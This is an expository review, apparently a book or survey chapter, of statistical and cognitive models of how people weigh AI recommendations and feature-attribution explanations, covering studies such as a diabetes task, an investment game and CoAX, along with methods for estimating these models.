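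It is hard to test whether highlighting matters, because the formula for explanations has no value of δ that means "no effect". The usual test fits the model twice, once with the parameter free and once with it fixed at its no-effect value, to see whether the free version fits better. In the two formulas for recommendations, that value is δ = 0. Without such a value in the formula for explanations, a fitted δ of 0.6 or 0.8 can't by itself show that anyone responded to the highlighting. An analyst could still check whether the formula predicts new decisions better than the unaided model σ(w·x), but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. A formula that multiplied a highlighted feature's weight by 1 + κ would avoid the problem, because κ = 0 would mean no effect. With κ = 0.5, the probability in the first row would rise from 0.73 to 0.85.

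### The diabetes experiment

To compare the three kinds of help, Li and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether a patient had diabetes from six facts: gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The AI was right 87% of the time. Of the 285 participants, 202 passed an attention check. The study randomly assigned participants to work alone (53 people), see the AI's recommendation and confidence immediately (50), see the recommendation after giving a first answer (53), or see only the two most influential features according to SHAP (46). Everyone practised on five cases with feedback and then judged 30 more.

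The researchers estimated the unaided weights from the group that worked alone, as a distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed set. They then fitted δ for each person in the other groups on half of that person's decisions and predicted the other half. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of these predictions, for which a coin toss would score 0.693.

| Model | Recommendation at once | Recommendation after first answer | Explanation alone |
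|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-shifting model | 0.435 | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| Logistic regression | 0.522 | 0.446 | 0.549 |
| Support vector machine | 0.530 | 0.461 | 0.603 |
| Boosted trees | 0.533 | 0.472 | 0.617 |
| Neural network | 0.656 | 0.554 | 0.606 |
| Utility model from the loan study | 0.573 | – | – |

When people saw a recommendation, the weight-shifting model did best on every measure. It correctly predicted 80.0% of decisions when the recommendation came immediately and 82.5% when it came after a first answer, compared with 76.8% and 81.2% for the best competing model. When people saw only explanations, logistic regression had better negative log-likelihood and accuracy (72.8% against 71.5%). The weight-shifting model did better only on the F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies positive decisions (0.791 against 0.767).

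The weight-shifting model's lead in the first two columns comes partly from extra data. The rival models were trained on only about 15 decisions from the person being predicted, whereas the weight-shifting model also used information on how 53 other people had weighed the facts. In the condition with a first answer, Li and colleagues replaced the distribution of weights with a single logistic model. This worsened the negative log-likelihood from 0.430 to 0.514 with five training decisions per person, but only from 0.394 to 0.416 with 25, so information about other people helps most when there is little data on the person being predicted.

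In the third column, which bears on explanations, the theory gave no advantage in likelihood. Logistic regression had twelve inputs (six facts and six highlights) and only about 15 decisions to learn from, but it still did slightly better than the model with one free number per person, δ. This is probably because the unaided weights are only a rough guide; they predicted 67.3% of decisions in the group that worked alone. A recommendation on the screen partly makes up for this. Without one, δ can't correct the weights for someone who cares more about age than the average participant does, whereas logistic regression can learn this from the person's own choices. Li and colleagues report that their model beats logistic regression in this condition too when there are fewer decisions to train on.

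### Intuitive and reflective thinkers

After the task, participants answered three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Li and colleagues called those who solved none intuitive, those who solved all three reflective, and the rest moderately reflective. With explanations alone, δ was significantly higher for intuitive people than for moderately reflective ones, but only slightly, and not significantly, higher than for reflective ones. In the introduction, Li and colleagues state the finding more strongly, as a larger effect on intuitive than on reflective decision makers.

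Recommendations had the opposite pattern. They affected reflective people more than they affected either of the other groups when they came immediately, or when they came later and agreed with the person's first answer. When they contradicted the first answer, the groups did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the AI was.

The result for explanations could instead reflect personal differences in how people weigh the facts. The model gives everyone in that condition the same distribution of unaided weights, so these differences affect δ. Suppose the highlights usually fall on blood glucose and HbA1c. Someone who always judges diabetes by those two readings will get a high δ even if they never look at the highlights. Intuitive people may use fewer facts. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to record how the same people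 decide before they see any explanation.

### Explanation scores as inputs to a network

Li and Yin make fewer assumptions about how an explanation works. Their two-layer neural network takes x, yᵐ, e and the product x⊙e as inputs. Here e is the full list of signed scores, whereas the diabetes experiment had only highlights.

The product is easiest to understand in a weighted sum. The three-term income model from the first section had log-odds of 0.4·x₁ + 0.8·yᵐ + 5·e₁, where x₁ is education and e₁ its score. In that model education has a weight of 0.4 whatever its bar looks like. Adding a term 2·x₁e₁ turns the part that depends on education into

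(0.4 + 2e₁)·x₁ + 5·e₁

so the weight on education is now 0.58 when its score is +0.09 and 0.22 when its score is −0.09. The effect of the bar also depends on the fact beside it. Changing the score from −0.09 to +0.09 adds 0.90 to the log-odds for a person of average education, 1.26 for someone one standard deviation above average, and 0.54 for someone one standard deviation below. Without the product, a weighted sum would have to add 0.90 for all three.

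If highlights are coded 0 and 1, adding the product of each feature and its highlight would also allow for highlights that have no effect, which the model currently can't represent. Each feature would have one weight when it is highlighted and another when it isn't, and the analyst could test whether the difference is zero.

Li and Yin say that the product of x and e reflects how people redirect their attention to the features that the explanation highlights. With signed scores, the product comes closer to measuring whether a feature's value and its score have the same sign. A long bar should draw attention whichever way it points, but the product raises a feature's weight when the score is positive and lowers it when the score is negative. A network with a hidden layer can transform these inputs in other ways, including one that responds to the length of a bar, and it could also learn an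 approximate product from x and e alone. Including the product as an input mainly removes the need to learn that pattern from a small dataset.

To train the network, Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each participant in four tasks. Two used tables of facts (income, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years), and two used short texts (whether a passage was biased, and whether it was toxic). Participants saw SHAP scores, LIME scores or an altered set in which the researchers had randomly hidden some scores and exaggerated others. The altered sets are useful because genuine scores are largely determined by the case and the AI, whereas the random changes add variation in e that is independent of both.

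| Task | AI accuracy | Participants | Accuracy of behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 0.74 |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 0.79 |
| Biased text | 79% | 72 | 0.65 |
| Toxic text | 86% | 42 | 0.76 |

The last column is the share of held-out decisions that the network predicted correctly, averaged over five splits of the data. For the texts, x was a numerical summary that BERT, a language model, produced of the passage. The paper doesn't explain how the network multiplies this summary by the scores for individual words.

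Li and Yin consider these accuracies reasonable, but they report no simpler model to compare them with. If participants had accepted 75% of recommendations, a rule that always predicts acceptance would be right 75% of the time. In a later experiment with SHAP and LIME scores, participants judged toxicity correctly more than 80% of the time, so a rule that always predicts the correct answer would have matched more than 80% of their decisions. The behaviour model's accuracy of 0.76 on the toxicity task is not impressive by comparison, although the participants were different and the model isn't told the right answer.

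Li and Yin also do not report a version of the network without e and x⊙e. The case and the recommendation alone could account for the accuracies, so the accuracies are not evidence that explanations affect decisions. Li and Yin's evidence for that effect comes from their later experiments, in which explanations altered with the help of the model changed what people decided.

### Weights measured before and after

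Unlike the diabetes experiment, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) recorded how the same people weighed the facts before any AI was involved. In the study, 607 people played an investment game. In each round, the player could keep ten units of money or hand them to a borrower. The player's money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay in an earlier study. Players saw ten of each borrower's traits, including personality scores, patience, gender and whether they had siblings.

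Players first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 with the help of an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay and was right about 70% of the time. Of these players, 301 also saw coloured LIME bars showing how each trait had contributed to the prediction, while the other 306 saw only the prediction. Finally, everyone decided again about the first ten borrowers without help. Players did not learn the results of their investments until the experiment was over.

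Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) published the study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, under the same main title and with a second experiment. They write the model, leaving aside terms for individual players, as

invest = β₁x + β₂(x × stage) + β₃(x × bars) + β₄(x × stage × bars)

where "stage" is 1 for decisions made with the AI and 0 for the earlier ones, and "bars" is 1 for people in the group with explanations. β₁ is the weight that the group without bars gave a trait at the start, and β₂ is how much that weight changed once the prediction appeared. β₃ is any difference between the groups at the start. β₄ is the additional change in the group with bars, and this is the effect of the explanation. (The article's text assigns the effect of the prediction to β₃, but in the formula as written it is β₂.)

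The estimates below, from the working paper, are the changes in the probability of investing when each trait rises by one standard deviation.

| Trait | Average size of LIME score | Group without bars, alone → with AI | Group with bars, alone → with AI | Effect of the bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.13 | −0.039 → −0.019 | −0.034 → −0.097 | −0.079 |
| Patience | 0.07 | +0.031 → +0.005 | +0.037 → +0.048 | +0.039 |
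| Agreeableness | 0.03 | +0.081 → +0.049 | +0.084 → +0.008 | −0.041 |

The weight on competitiveness changed by +0.020 without bars and by −0.063 with them, a difference of −0.083. In the joint regression, the difference is −0.079. Players' weights became more like the AI's. Competitiveness had the longest bars, and it went from a minor consideration to the most important trait. Agreeableness had been the most important trait, but its bars were short, and players almost stopped using it.

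The working paper also reports that the bars made players less willing to invest in men. The published version no longer interprets that estimate, because being male had lowered investment significantly in only one of the two groups before the AI appeared. It likewise does not interpret the estimates for conscientiousness, neuroticism and having younger siblings.

The prediction without bars reduced the weight on most traits, significantly for agreeableness, patience and having older siblings. The weight-shifting formula for recommendations can't easily produce this. It raises every weight when the AI recommends +1 and lowers every weight when it recommends −1, or the other way round for someone who distrusts the AI, so the weights don't shrink towards zero over a balanced set of cases. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method, because Bauer and colleagues model the probability directly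 rather than the log-odds, and any trait moves a probability less once a strong prediction has pushed it towards 0 or 1.

With the bars on the screen, players also gave the prediction about a quarter less weight. They went against it in 27.8% of cases, compared with 22.6% for players without bars, although both groups thought the AI was about equally accurate. As a result, they made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% without bars and 69.3% if they had always followed the AI. Most of this loss came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, players with bars refused to invest in 46.5% of cases and players without bars in 21.2%. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so players who also held that trait against the borrower were counting it twice.

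### Weights that stay changed

When players judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI, those who had seen bars still gave more weight to competitiveness and patience than they had at the start, compared with the other group. Their weight on agreeableness had returned to roughly its old level. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people keep what confirms their beliefs and drop what contradicts them, but this experiment alone supports that only weakly. In the working paper, the lasting change for competitiveness is significant only at the 10% level, and finding a significant change in the weight on one trait but not on another does not show that the two changes differ.

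Their second experiment measured beliefs directly. They asked 153 German property professionals how many euros per square metre a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to a flat's price. The professionals answered before and after making eight estimates, either alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros. Beliefs moved by an average of €166 in the group without help, €165 in the group with predictions and €299 in the group that also saw explanations, so the additional change came from seeing the explanations rather than the predictions.

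The regression for the group with explanations models the final belief as a weighted combination of the earlier belief and the SHAP value. Each additional €100 in the SHAP value moved the final belief by about €47 when the SHAP value and the earlier belief had the same sign, and by about €30 when they had opposite signs. For beliefs that people had been confident about, the figures were about €45 for the same sign and €15 for opposite signs. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not significant. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone who follows Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their earlier belief. That is true if the person already knows how good the AI is. Someone who is unsure has reason to trust an AI more when its explanations fit what they know about the market, which would produce a similar pattern.

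Professionals who had seen explanations also applied their new beliefs to a market that the explanations had not covered. For a flat in Chemnitz, in a district with few Green voters, they estimated an average of €3,140 per square metre, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141.

Lasting changes of this kind are a problem for the weight-shifting model, which treats each decision separately and takes w from people who never saw an AI. If the bars in early trials change how people read later cases, their unaided weights will differ from the comparison group's, and the model will attribute the effect of earlier explanations to the current one.

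## Step-by-step models of how people read an explanation

The models in the previous section give the explanation a weight, but they don't describe what a person does between looking at the scores and choosing an answer. Two teams have each written these steps as a formula. Both tested their formulas on forward simulation, in which people guess the AI's output, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people accept or reject advice.

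### Comparing the explanation with one's own

People who know nothing about a stranger's opinions tend to assume those opinions resemble their own. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people make the same assumption, called belief projection, about an AI. An explanation from the AI can correct this assumption. The person compares the AI's explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer, then shifts their guess about the AI's answer towards the one whose explanation is most similar.

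The theory covers saliency maps, which are heat maps that score how much each pixel of an image influenced the AI. The scores run from 0 to 1 and have no sign, so a saliency map is a form of feature importance. For an image x, a map e and a label c, the probability that the person thinks the AI chose c follows Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x)·P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x)·P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over the possible labels. P(c | x) is the person's guess without an explanation, and p(e | c, x) measures how readily the person would have given the map e as a reason for c:

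p(e | c, x) = λ·exp(−λ(1 − s_c))

Here s_c is the cosine similarity between the map on the screen and the person's own map for c. It is 1 when both maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no highlighted pixels. The only free parameter, λ, sets how much a difference between the maps matters.

With two labels, the formula reduces to an addition:

log-odds of label 1 = log-odds without the map + λ(s₁ − s₂)

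Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a weather vane, and people expect the AI to answer "barn" rather than "flagpole" with probability 0.70. The AI's map highlights the weather vane, so its similarity to people's own maps is 0.4 for "barn" and 0.7 for "flagpole". With λ = 5, the log-odds of "barn" fall from 0.85 to −0.65, and the probability falls to 0.34. The change depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so a map that is equally unlike both of people's own maps would leave the probability at 0.70.

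### The image experiment

Yang, Folke and Shafto used 89 images that a classifier had labelled, 30 of them correctly. For each image, participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given. One was the true label. The other was the AI's label when the AI was wrong, or a label it often confused with the true one when it was right.

The researchers estimated P(c | x) from the answers of 41 people who saw no maps, and compared the model's predictions with the answers of 46 people who did. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for the true label and for the alternative, and the model used the average outlines as people's "own" maps. Because the model combines averages from different groups, it can predict what share of people will choose a label, but it can't show that any one person makes the comparison.

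Without maps, people guessed that the AI had given the true label in 73% of trials. The table shows how often their guesses matched the AI's output.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| No map, observed | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Map, observed | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Map, predicted by the model | 0.45 | 0.84 |

An earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), had similar results. The group given both saliency maps and example images predicted 44% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 33% for people without explanations. But it predicted only 79% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 85% for people without explanations.

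Neither experiment can separate belief projection from a general belief that AI systems are accurate. People think their own answers are true, so assuming that the AI agrees with them leads to the same guess as assuming that it is right.

There is better evidence that people use the map. Across images, the model's predictions correlate at 0.86 with the observed rates of matching guesses, but much of that correlation comes from the gap between the AI's right and wrong answers, which also appears without maps. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the full model with one that leaves out the map and uses the no-map group's answers as its predictions. They predicted the result for each image after fitting λ to the other 88. The full model's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024), so the similarity term adds information.

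The full model also beat a version that compared maps by adding up pixel differences, but only by 0.005. It beat a third version by 0.015, but few people would have expected that version to work, because it treats similarities of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally convincing.

The additive form deserves some caution because rules that add log-odds did worst in Kovach and colleagues' study of how far advice moves individual beliefs, although here the formula only has to match a group's average. The team also hasn't tested it on tables or text. To apply it to the income task, an analyst would first have to ask people to draw the bars they would expect for "above" and for "below".

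### Strategies heard from people thinking aloud

To build the second model, CoAX, Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 university students to think aloud while they guessed an AI's output from five facts. Each student worked with two of three displays: no explanation, importance scores or signed attributions. After each guess, the student learned the AI's answer.

When shown attributions, everyone compared the bars for one label with the bars for the other and chose the label with the larger total, often looking only at the longest bars. With no explanation, people picked a few facts that seemed to matter in general and recalled earlier cases that were similar in those respects.

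Importance scores led to more varied reasoning, because the bars no longer showed a direction. Some students supplied the directions from experience and then added up the bars. Others used the longest bars to decide which facts to compare with earlier cases. A few ignored the facts and looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as the wine being of one type whenever the acidity bar was longer than the alcohol bar. Some found the scores confusing and went back to the facts they had relied on before.

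CoAX turns these reports into four strategies.

| Strategy | Name in CoAX | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Attribution sum | Adds the scores, with their signs |
| Salient features | Salient-features categorization | Recalls cases that are similar on the facts with the largest scores in this case |
| Habitual features | Sensitive-features categorization | Recalls cases that are similar on the facts that have best separated the labels so far |
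| Importance patterns | Importance categorization | Recalls cases with similar scores, whatever their facts |

### Remembering similar cases

The last three strategies share a model of memory. Each practice case stays in memory along with the AI's answer, and its influence on a new guess is

S = exp(−α·d + A), with A = −0.5·ln(Δt)

where d is the distance between the two cases, α is the person's sensitivity to distance, and Δt is the time since the person saw the old case. Since exp(A) is 1/√Δt, a case from four times as long ago counts half as much. If A is below a threshold ρ, the person has forgotten the case. The probability of guessing a label is that label's share of the total influence.

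Suppose α is 20 and a person remembers two income profiles. The AI answered "above" for one, which is at distance 0.05 and was seen 4 time units ago, and "below" for the other, which is at distance 0.02 and was seen 25 time units ago. Their influences are 0.18 and 0.13, so the probability of guessing "above" is 0.58. The more recent case has more influence even though the older one is more similar.

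The strategies differ in what goes into d. For habitual features, CoAX takes each fact's average in the remembered cases with one label, subtracts its average in those with the other, and divides by the standard error of the difference. It keeps the k facts with the largest results. For salient features, it takes the k facts with the largest importance scores in the current case, so the facts can change between cases. For importance patterns, it uses the importance scores instead of the facts.

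### Adding up the bars

When the display gives signed attributions, the adding-up strategy needs no memory:

P(guess = +1) = σ(ζ·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

where ζ is the person's sensitivity to the total. Attributions of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05 sum to 0.25. With ζ = 8, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of guessing +1 is 0.88. That sensitivity is high for illustration: Rawshan and colleagues searched only values up to 5, and the average fitted value was 2.83, at which the same bars give 0.67.

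An importance display of the same case omits the −0.10 bar. In CoAX, the person infers the directions of the other two bars by recalling cases with a similar value for each fact. If the person gets both directions right, the total is 0.35 and the probability (again with ζ = 8) is 0.94, which is higher than with the full attributions because the opposing bar is missing. If the person gets only the longest bar's direction wrong, the total is −0.25 and the probability is 0.12.

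### The study of 335 participants

To test the strategies on more people, the researchers recruited 335 online participants, not counting 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Each participant was given one of the three displays and one of three tasks, in which the AI predicted an income bracket, a type of forest or the quality of a wine. Each completed two sessions, with ten practice cases and feedback, then 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without it. The test cases had no feedback.

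The table shows how often participants guessed the AI's output correctly, with the rate for simulated CoAX participants in brackets.

| Display | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, on screen during the test | 86% (79%) | 95% (96%) | 84% (81%) |
| Importance scores, on screen during the test | 80% (77%) | 62% (65%) | 65% (66%) |
| Attributions in practice only | 80% (73%) | 57% (56%) | 67% (68%) |
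| Importance scores in practice only | 74% (69%) | 59% (58%) | 69% (69%) |
| No explanation at any time | 68% (61%) | 58% (56%) | 61% (65%) |

Signed bars helped most when people could see them. In the forest task, the bars showed SHAP scores, which account exactly for the AI's output, and people were nearly always right. People did less well in the other two tasks, which used LIME. This may be because LIME scores need not add up to the output, although the tasks and the AI models also differed.

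Rawshan and colleagues also report lasting learning. They say that people who had practised with explanations did significantly better once the explanations were removed than people who had never had any. Their detailed tests give little support to this, since of the six comparisons (two displays on three tasks), only the one for importance scores on the wine task is significant.

### How common each strategy was

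For each participant and session, the researchers fitted every candidate strategy and kept the one with the best score. When the screen showed attributions, the best fit was adding them up for every participant not classed as guessing at random. This result is less informative than it sounds, because adding up was the only strategy the researchers had heard for this display in the first study. The tutorial had also explained what the colours meant, and the screening questions had removed people who misread them.

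When the attributions disappeared, between 32% and 65% of participants, depending on the task, kept adding them up from memory. The rest relied on habitual features.

| Strategy with importance scores on screen | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Adding up | 37–39% |
| Habitual features | 22–35% |
| Salient features | 18–37% |
| Importance patterns | 3–7% |

The second row suggests that a quarter or more of participants in some tasks did not use the scores they were shown. But 18 answers are not many for telling these strategies apart, because three of them can lead to the same guess when a case has high alcohol and a long alcohol bar. In Biswas and colleagues' study of belief updating, simulations showed that the fitting method often picked the wrong model. Rawshan and colleagues do not report a similar check.

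Random guessing was the best-fitting strategy for 14.2% of participants. The researchers suggest that these people may not have been trying, and exclude them when comparing strategies. Some may instead have used a strategy that CoAX doesn't include, or a weak version of one that it does. The selection score penalizes each parameter, and random guessing has none, so a strategy with three parameters replaces it only if it raises the typical probability of the person's actual answers from 0.50 to about 0.64.

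### Does CoAX fit better than its rivals?

The selection score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is again better:

BIC = 2 × total negative log-likelihood + k·ln(n)

where k is now the number of parameters and n the number of answers. With 18 answers, each parameter costs 2.9 points. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per answer, followed by the BIC.

| Model | No explanation | Importance scores | Attributions |
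|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 / 27.7 | 0.60 / 27.4 | 0.58 / 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.58 / 26.7 | 0.59 / 27.0 | 0.46 / 22.3 |
| Small neural network | 0.61 / 27.7 | 0.60 / 27.4 | 0.43 / 21.3 |
| CoAX | 0.47 / 26.0 | 0.38 / 25.8 | 0.31 / 25.7 |

Rawshan and colleagues conclude that CoAX fits human decisions better than the machine-learning models, and take this as a sign that its strategies capture people's reasoning rather than mere correlations. CoAX has the lowest negative log-likelihood for every display. However, the researchers chose each person's strategy and parameters using the same 18 answers they used to score the model, which favours more flexible models.

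BIC is meant to correct for that, and it reverses the ranking for attributions. CoAX scores 25.7, worse than both the neural network and nearest neighbours, although the paper marks its score as the best. By the paper's own measure, the claim therefore fails for attributions, the display on which people's reasoning was most uniform.

The BIC values also have a problem, though. The gap between the two measures implies that the BIC for CoAX with attributions was calculated with about five parameters, whereas the paper lists three for each strategy. With three, its BIC would be 19.8, which is lower than the network's (though a count of three ignores the freedom to choose among strategies). A coin toss, which has no parameters, scores 25.0, which is lower than CoAX's average for every display. That should be impossible if the researchers kept the strategy with the lowest BIC each time and counted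 no parameters for random guessing. They must have counted parameters differently when choosing strategies and when calculating the published BIC values, so those values can't settle the question either way.

The choice of rival models weakens the claim further. Each one learned from the AI's answers to the ten practice cases, not from people's guesses, and the researchers then adjusted two settings, such as the number of neighbours, to match the participant's answers. The neural network had to learn from ten examples that the scores should be added, while CoAX had the sum built in. The comparison therefore shows that CoAX imitates a human learner better than some general-purpose learning algorithms do, but not that it would predict better than a behaviour model trained on human choices, such as a logistic regression with the facts and scores as inputs.

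When the display shows attributions, CoAX is a logistic regression with one input, the sum of the attribution scores. Its low negative log-likelihood there supports the idea that people add up the scores, but is not evidence about memory. Evidence for the memory model has to come from the other displays, where CoAX's lead is large in likelihood but small in BIC.

CoAX reproduces the pattern of average accuracy well. For the income task, Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between simulated and human rates. But a correlation does not reflect a constant gap, and on this task the simulated participants are less accurate than the real ones for all five displays, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The forest and wine tasks show no such pattern. Real participants probably knew something about who earns a high income, whereas the simulated ones are based only on the practice cases. Belief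 projection includes what CoAX lacks here, the guess people already have before they see the AI do anything.

### Why people might choose one strategy over another

CoAX infers which strategy a person used but not why. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, the same team's companion paper, add a reason: people trade accuracy against time. Their model, CoXAM, gives each strategy the value

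V = U − γ·T

where U is the probability of a correct guess, T is the time the strategy takes in seconds, and γ is what a second is worth to the person. If one strategy is right 75% of the time and takes 11 seconds, another is right 72% of the time and takes 9 seconds, and γ is 0.02, the values are 0.53 and 0.54. The person chooses the faster strategy and gives up three points of accuracy. The times are rough assumptions (one second to read a number, two for a mental calculation).

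CoXAM covers explanations that stay the same for every case, either a list of weights or a decision tree. In a study of 340 people who guessed an AI's classifications of wines and mushrooms, it had a lower negative log-likelihood than its rivals for every combination of task and explanation, and a lower BIC for five of the six. The exception was mushrooms with a decision tree, where a model that gives the tree's answers with a fixed rate of slips had a BIC of 47.1, compared with 52.5 for CoXAM. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the rival having fewer parameters. The result also means that those participants can be adequately described as following the tree and sometimes slipping, without modelling how they choose strategies. As with CoAX, none of the rivals learned directly from human choices.

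### Simulated experiments

Rawshan and colleagues also used the fitted model to create 100 simulated participants per condition, and varied the amount of practice, the number of facts and the method that computed the scores. They present the results as hypotheses for later studies:

- With attributions on the screen, accuracy is highest and does not depend on practice. Without an explanation, it rises over the first practice cases and then levels off.
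- More facts make guessing harder without an explanation but easier with attributions.
- SHAP and LIME help about equally, though LIME attributions help somewhat less. A simpler method, input gradients, helps least.

The first result for attributions follows from the formula, because adding up uses nothing from the practice cases. The second depends on the assumption that the simulated participants' strategies and parameters, which were fitted to displays with five facts, still apply with nine. Real people might tire of adding, or look only at the two longest bars. The model could easily be wrong, so a study with nine facts and real participants would be a useful test.

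### From guessing the output to deciding the case

Everyone in the attribution condition used the adding-up strategy, but we can't infer from this how many people follow the bars in their own decisions, because people who decide a case can already see the AI's recommendation. Rawshan and colleagues expect that people may switch strategies when the task changes. They suggest giving the simulated person two estimates, one of the AI's answer and one of the correct answer, and combining them with a decision model like the one for loans, but they have not tested this.

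The memory model should transfer more easily. If people learn the correct answers to past cases instead of the AI's answers, the same formula gives their independent judgement, which had to come from a pilot study in the loan model. An explanation could then change that judgement through the salient-features strategy, since long bars would determine which past cases people recall. This can't be the only way explanations change judgement. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, players began to weigh competitiveness heavily after seeing long bars for it, even though they had no outcomes to remember because they hadn't yet learned whether any borrower had repaid.

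Belief projection would also work differently. A person who can see the recommendation doesn't have to guess it, but can still compare the AI's explanation with their own and become suspicious if the two differ. That would help them reject some wrong recommendations, but would also lead them to reject some right ones, because an AI can reach a correct answer using features that a person would have ignored.

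## Estimating the models and telling effects apart

The formulas in the previous sections do not specify the weights, so the analyst has to estimate them from recorded choices. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the weights that make those choices most probable.

### The likelihood of a series of choices

Suppose a model gives a probability pₜ that a person accepts the recommendation on trial t. If the person does accept, the model gave probability pₜ to what happened. If the person rejects, it gave 1 − pₜ. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all trials. With dₜ = 1 for acceptance and dₜ = 0 for rejection, it is

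L = ∏ pₜ^dₜ · (1 − pₜ)^(1 − dₜ)

In an invented model with one weight, w, the log-odds that a person accepts a recommendation are w·s, where s is the total support the bars give it. The person accepts twice and rejects once. The table shows the probability of each recorded choice under three values of w.

| Trial | Support s | Choice | w = 0 | w = 3.8 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Accepts | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
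| 2 | 0.2 | Accepts | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Rejects | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood | | | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.103 |
| Average NLL | | | 0.693 | 0.575 | 0.757 |

The likelihood peaks at about w = 3.8. A smaller weight makes the two acceptances less probable, and a larger one makes the rejection too improbable.

Software maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Wilson and Collins (2019) point out in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that a product of many probabilities can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero. For 1,170 choices with a probability of 0.5 each, the likelihood is about 10⁻³⁵², too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. Reversing the sign of the log-likelihood and dividing by the number of trials gives the average negative log-likelihood.

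If the person had accepted all three times, the weight w would have no best value, because increasing it would always raise the likelihood. The same happens in a real experiment with anyone who accepts every recommendation.

The log-likelihood of a neural network can have many peaks, unlike that of logistic regression, so Wilson and Collins advise repeating the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Li and Yin describe their network as a maximum-likelihood fit, but they stopped training after ten passes through the data. With four fifths of the income choices used for training, in batches of 128, ten passes make about 80 updates. Their optimizer moves each weight by roughly 0.0001 per update, so no weight can have moved much more than 0.01 from its random starting value. Many small changes can add up across a network, and stopping early limits overfitting,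 but the result may be well short of the maximum likelihood.

### Fifteen choices per person

The income task had 78 participants who each made 15 decisions, for a total of 1,170. A weighted sum with a term for each of the seven facts, seven scores and seven products, plus the recommendation and a constant, has 23 weights. If we fit that many weights to one person's 15 decisions, the model can reproduce almost any pattern perfectly and still fail to predict that person's next decision.

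Fifteen choices are too few to estimate even the one-weight model precisely. If the true weight is 3.8 and the bars support the recommendation by 0.3 on every trial, the standard error is about 2, so estimates for identical people would typically range from about 0 to 8. With 1,170 independent choices, the standard error would be 0.23.

Analysts therefore often pool everyone's choices and fit one set of weights. Wang and colleagues did this for the loan data and state that they are modelling an average decision maker. Li and Yin's network does not take the decision maker's identity as an input either. Pooling causes two problems. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so 1,170 choices from 78 people contain less information than 1,170 from different people, and standard errors that ignore this are too small. The average weights may also not match any actual person's. If half the participants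 ignore the bars (w = 0) and the other half follow them closely (w = 8), a pooled model gives everyone a weight of around 4.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling and separate fits. It gives person i the weight

wᵢ = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ω

where μ is the group's average weight and ω is how much people differ. The analyst estimates μ, ω and every wᵢ from all the data together. Each person's estimate is then roughly an average of their own data and the group mean, weighted by precision. Suppose μ is 4, ω is 1 and someone's 15 choices alone suggest a weight of 8, with a standard error of 2. The hierarchical estimate is

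(8/2² + 4/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 4.8

If ten times as many choices supported the same weight, the estimate would be 6.9. People who accept everything also get a finite weight, because information from the group keeps their estimate from growing without limit.

Assuming a normal distribution suits the example of ignorers and followers badly, because the distribution would peak at 4, where there is nobody. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the population as a mixture of several types of decision maker, each with its own decision process. The analyst estimates one set of weights for each type and the probability that each person belongs to that type. This needs far fewer parameters than fitting each person separately and could recover the two groups in the example.

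### A distribution of weights from people working alone

In the diabetes study, Li and colleagues pool one part of the model and not the other. They first estimate the unaided weights w from the 53 people who worked alone. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the unaided decisions, D, to give a posterior distribution over w. This posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with a normal distribution, q, whose mean and covariance minimize

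KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[ln P(D | w)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. The second is the average log-likelihood of the unaided decisions when w is drawn from q. Minimizing the first term minus the second, a technique called variational inference, finds a distribution that explains the decisions while staying close to the prior.

With q fixed, Li and colleagues fit the shift δ separately for each person who had AI help. They choose the δ that makes the person's decisions most probable after averaging over the possible unaided weights.

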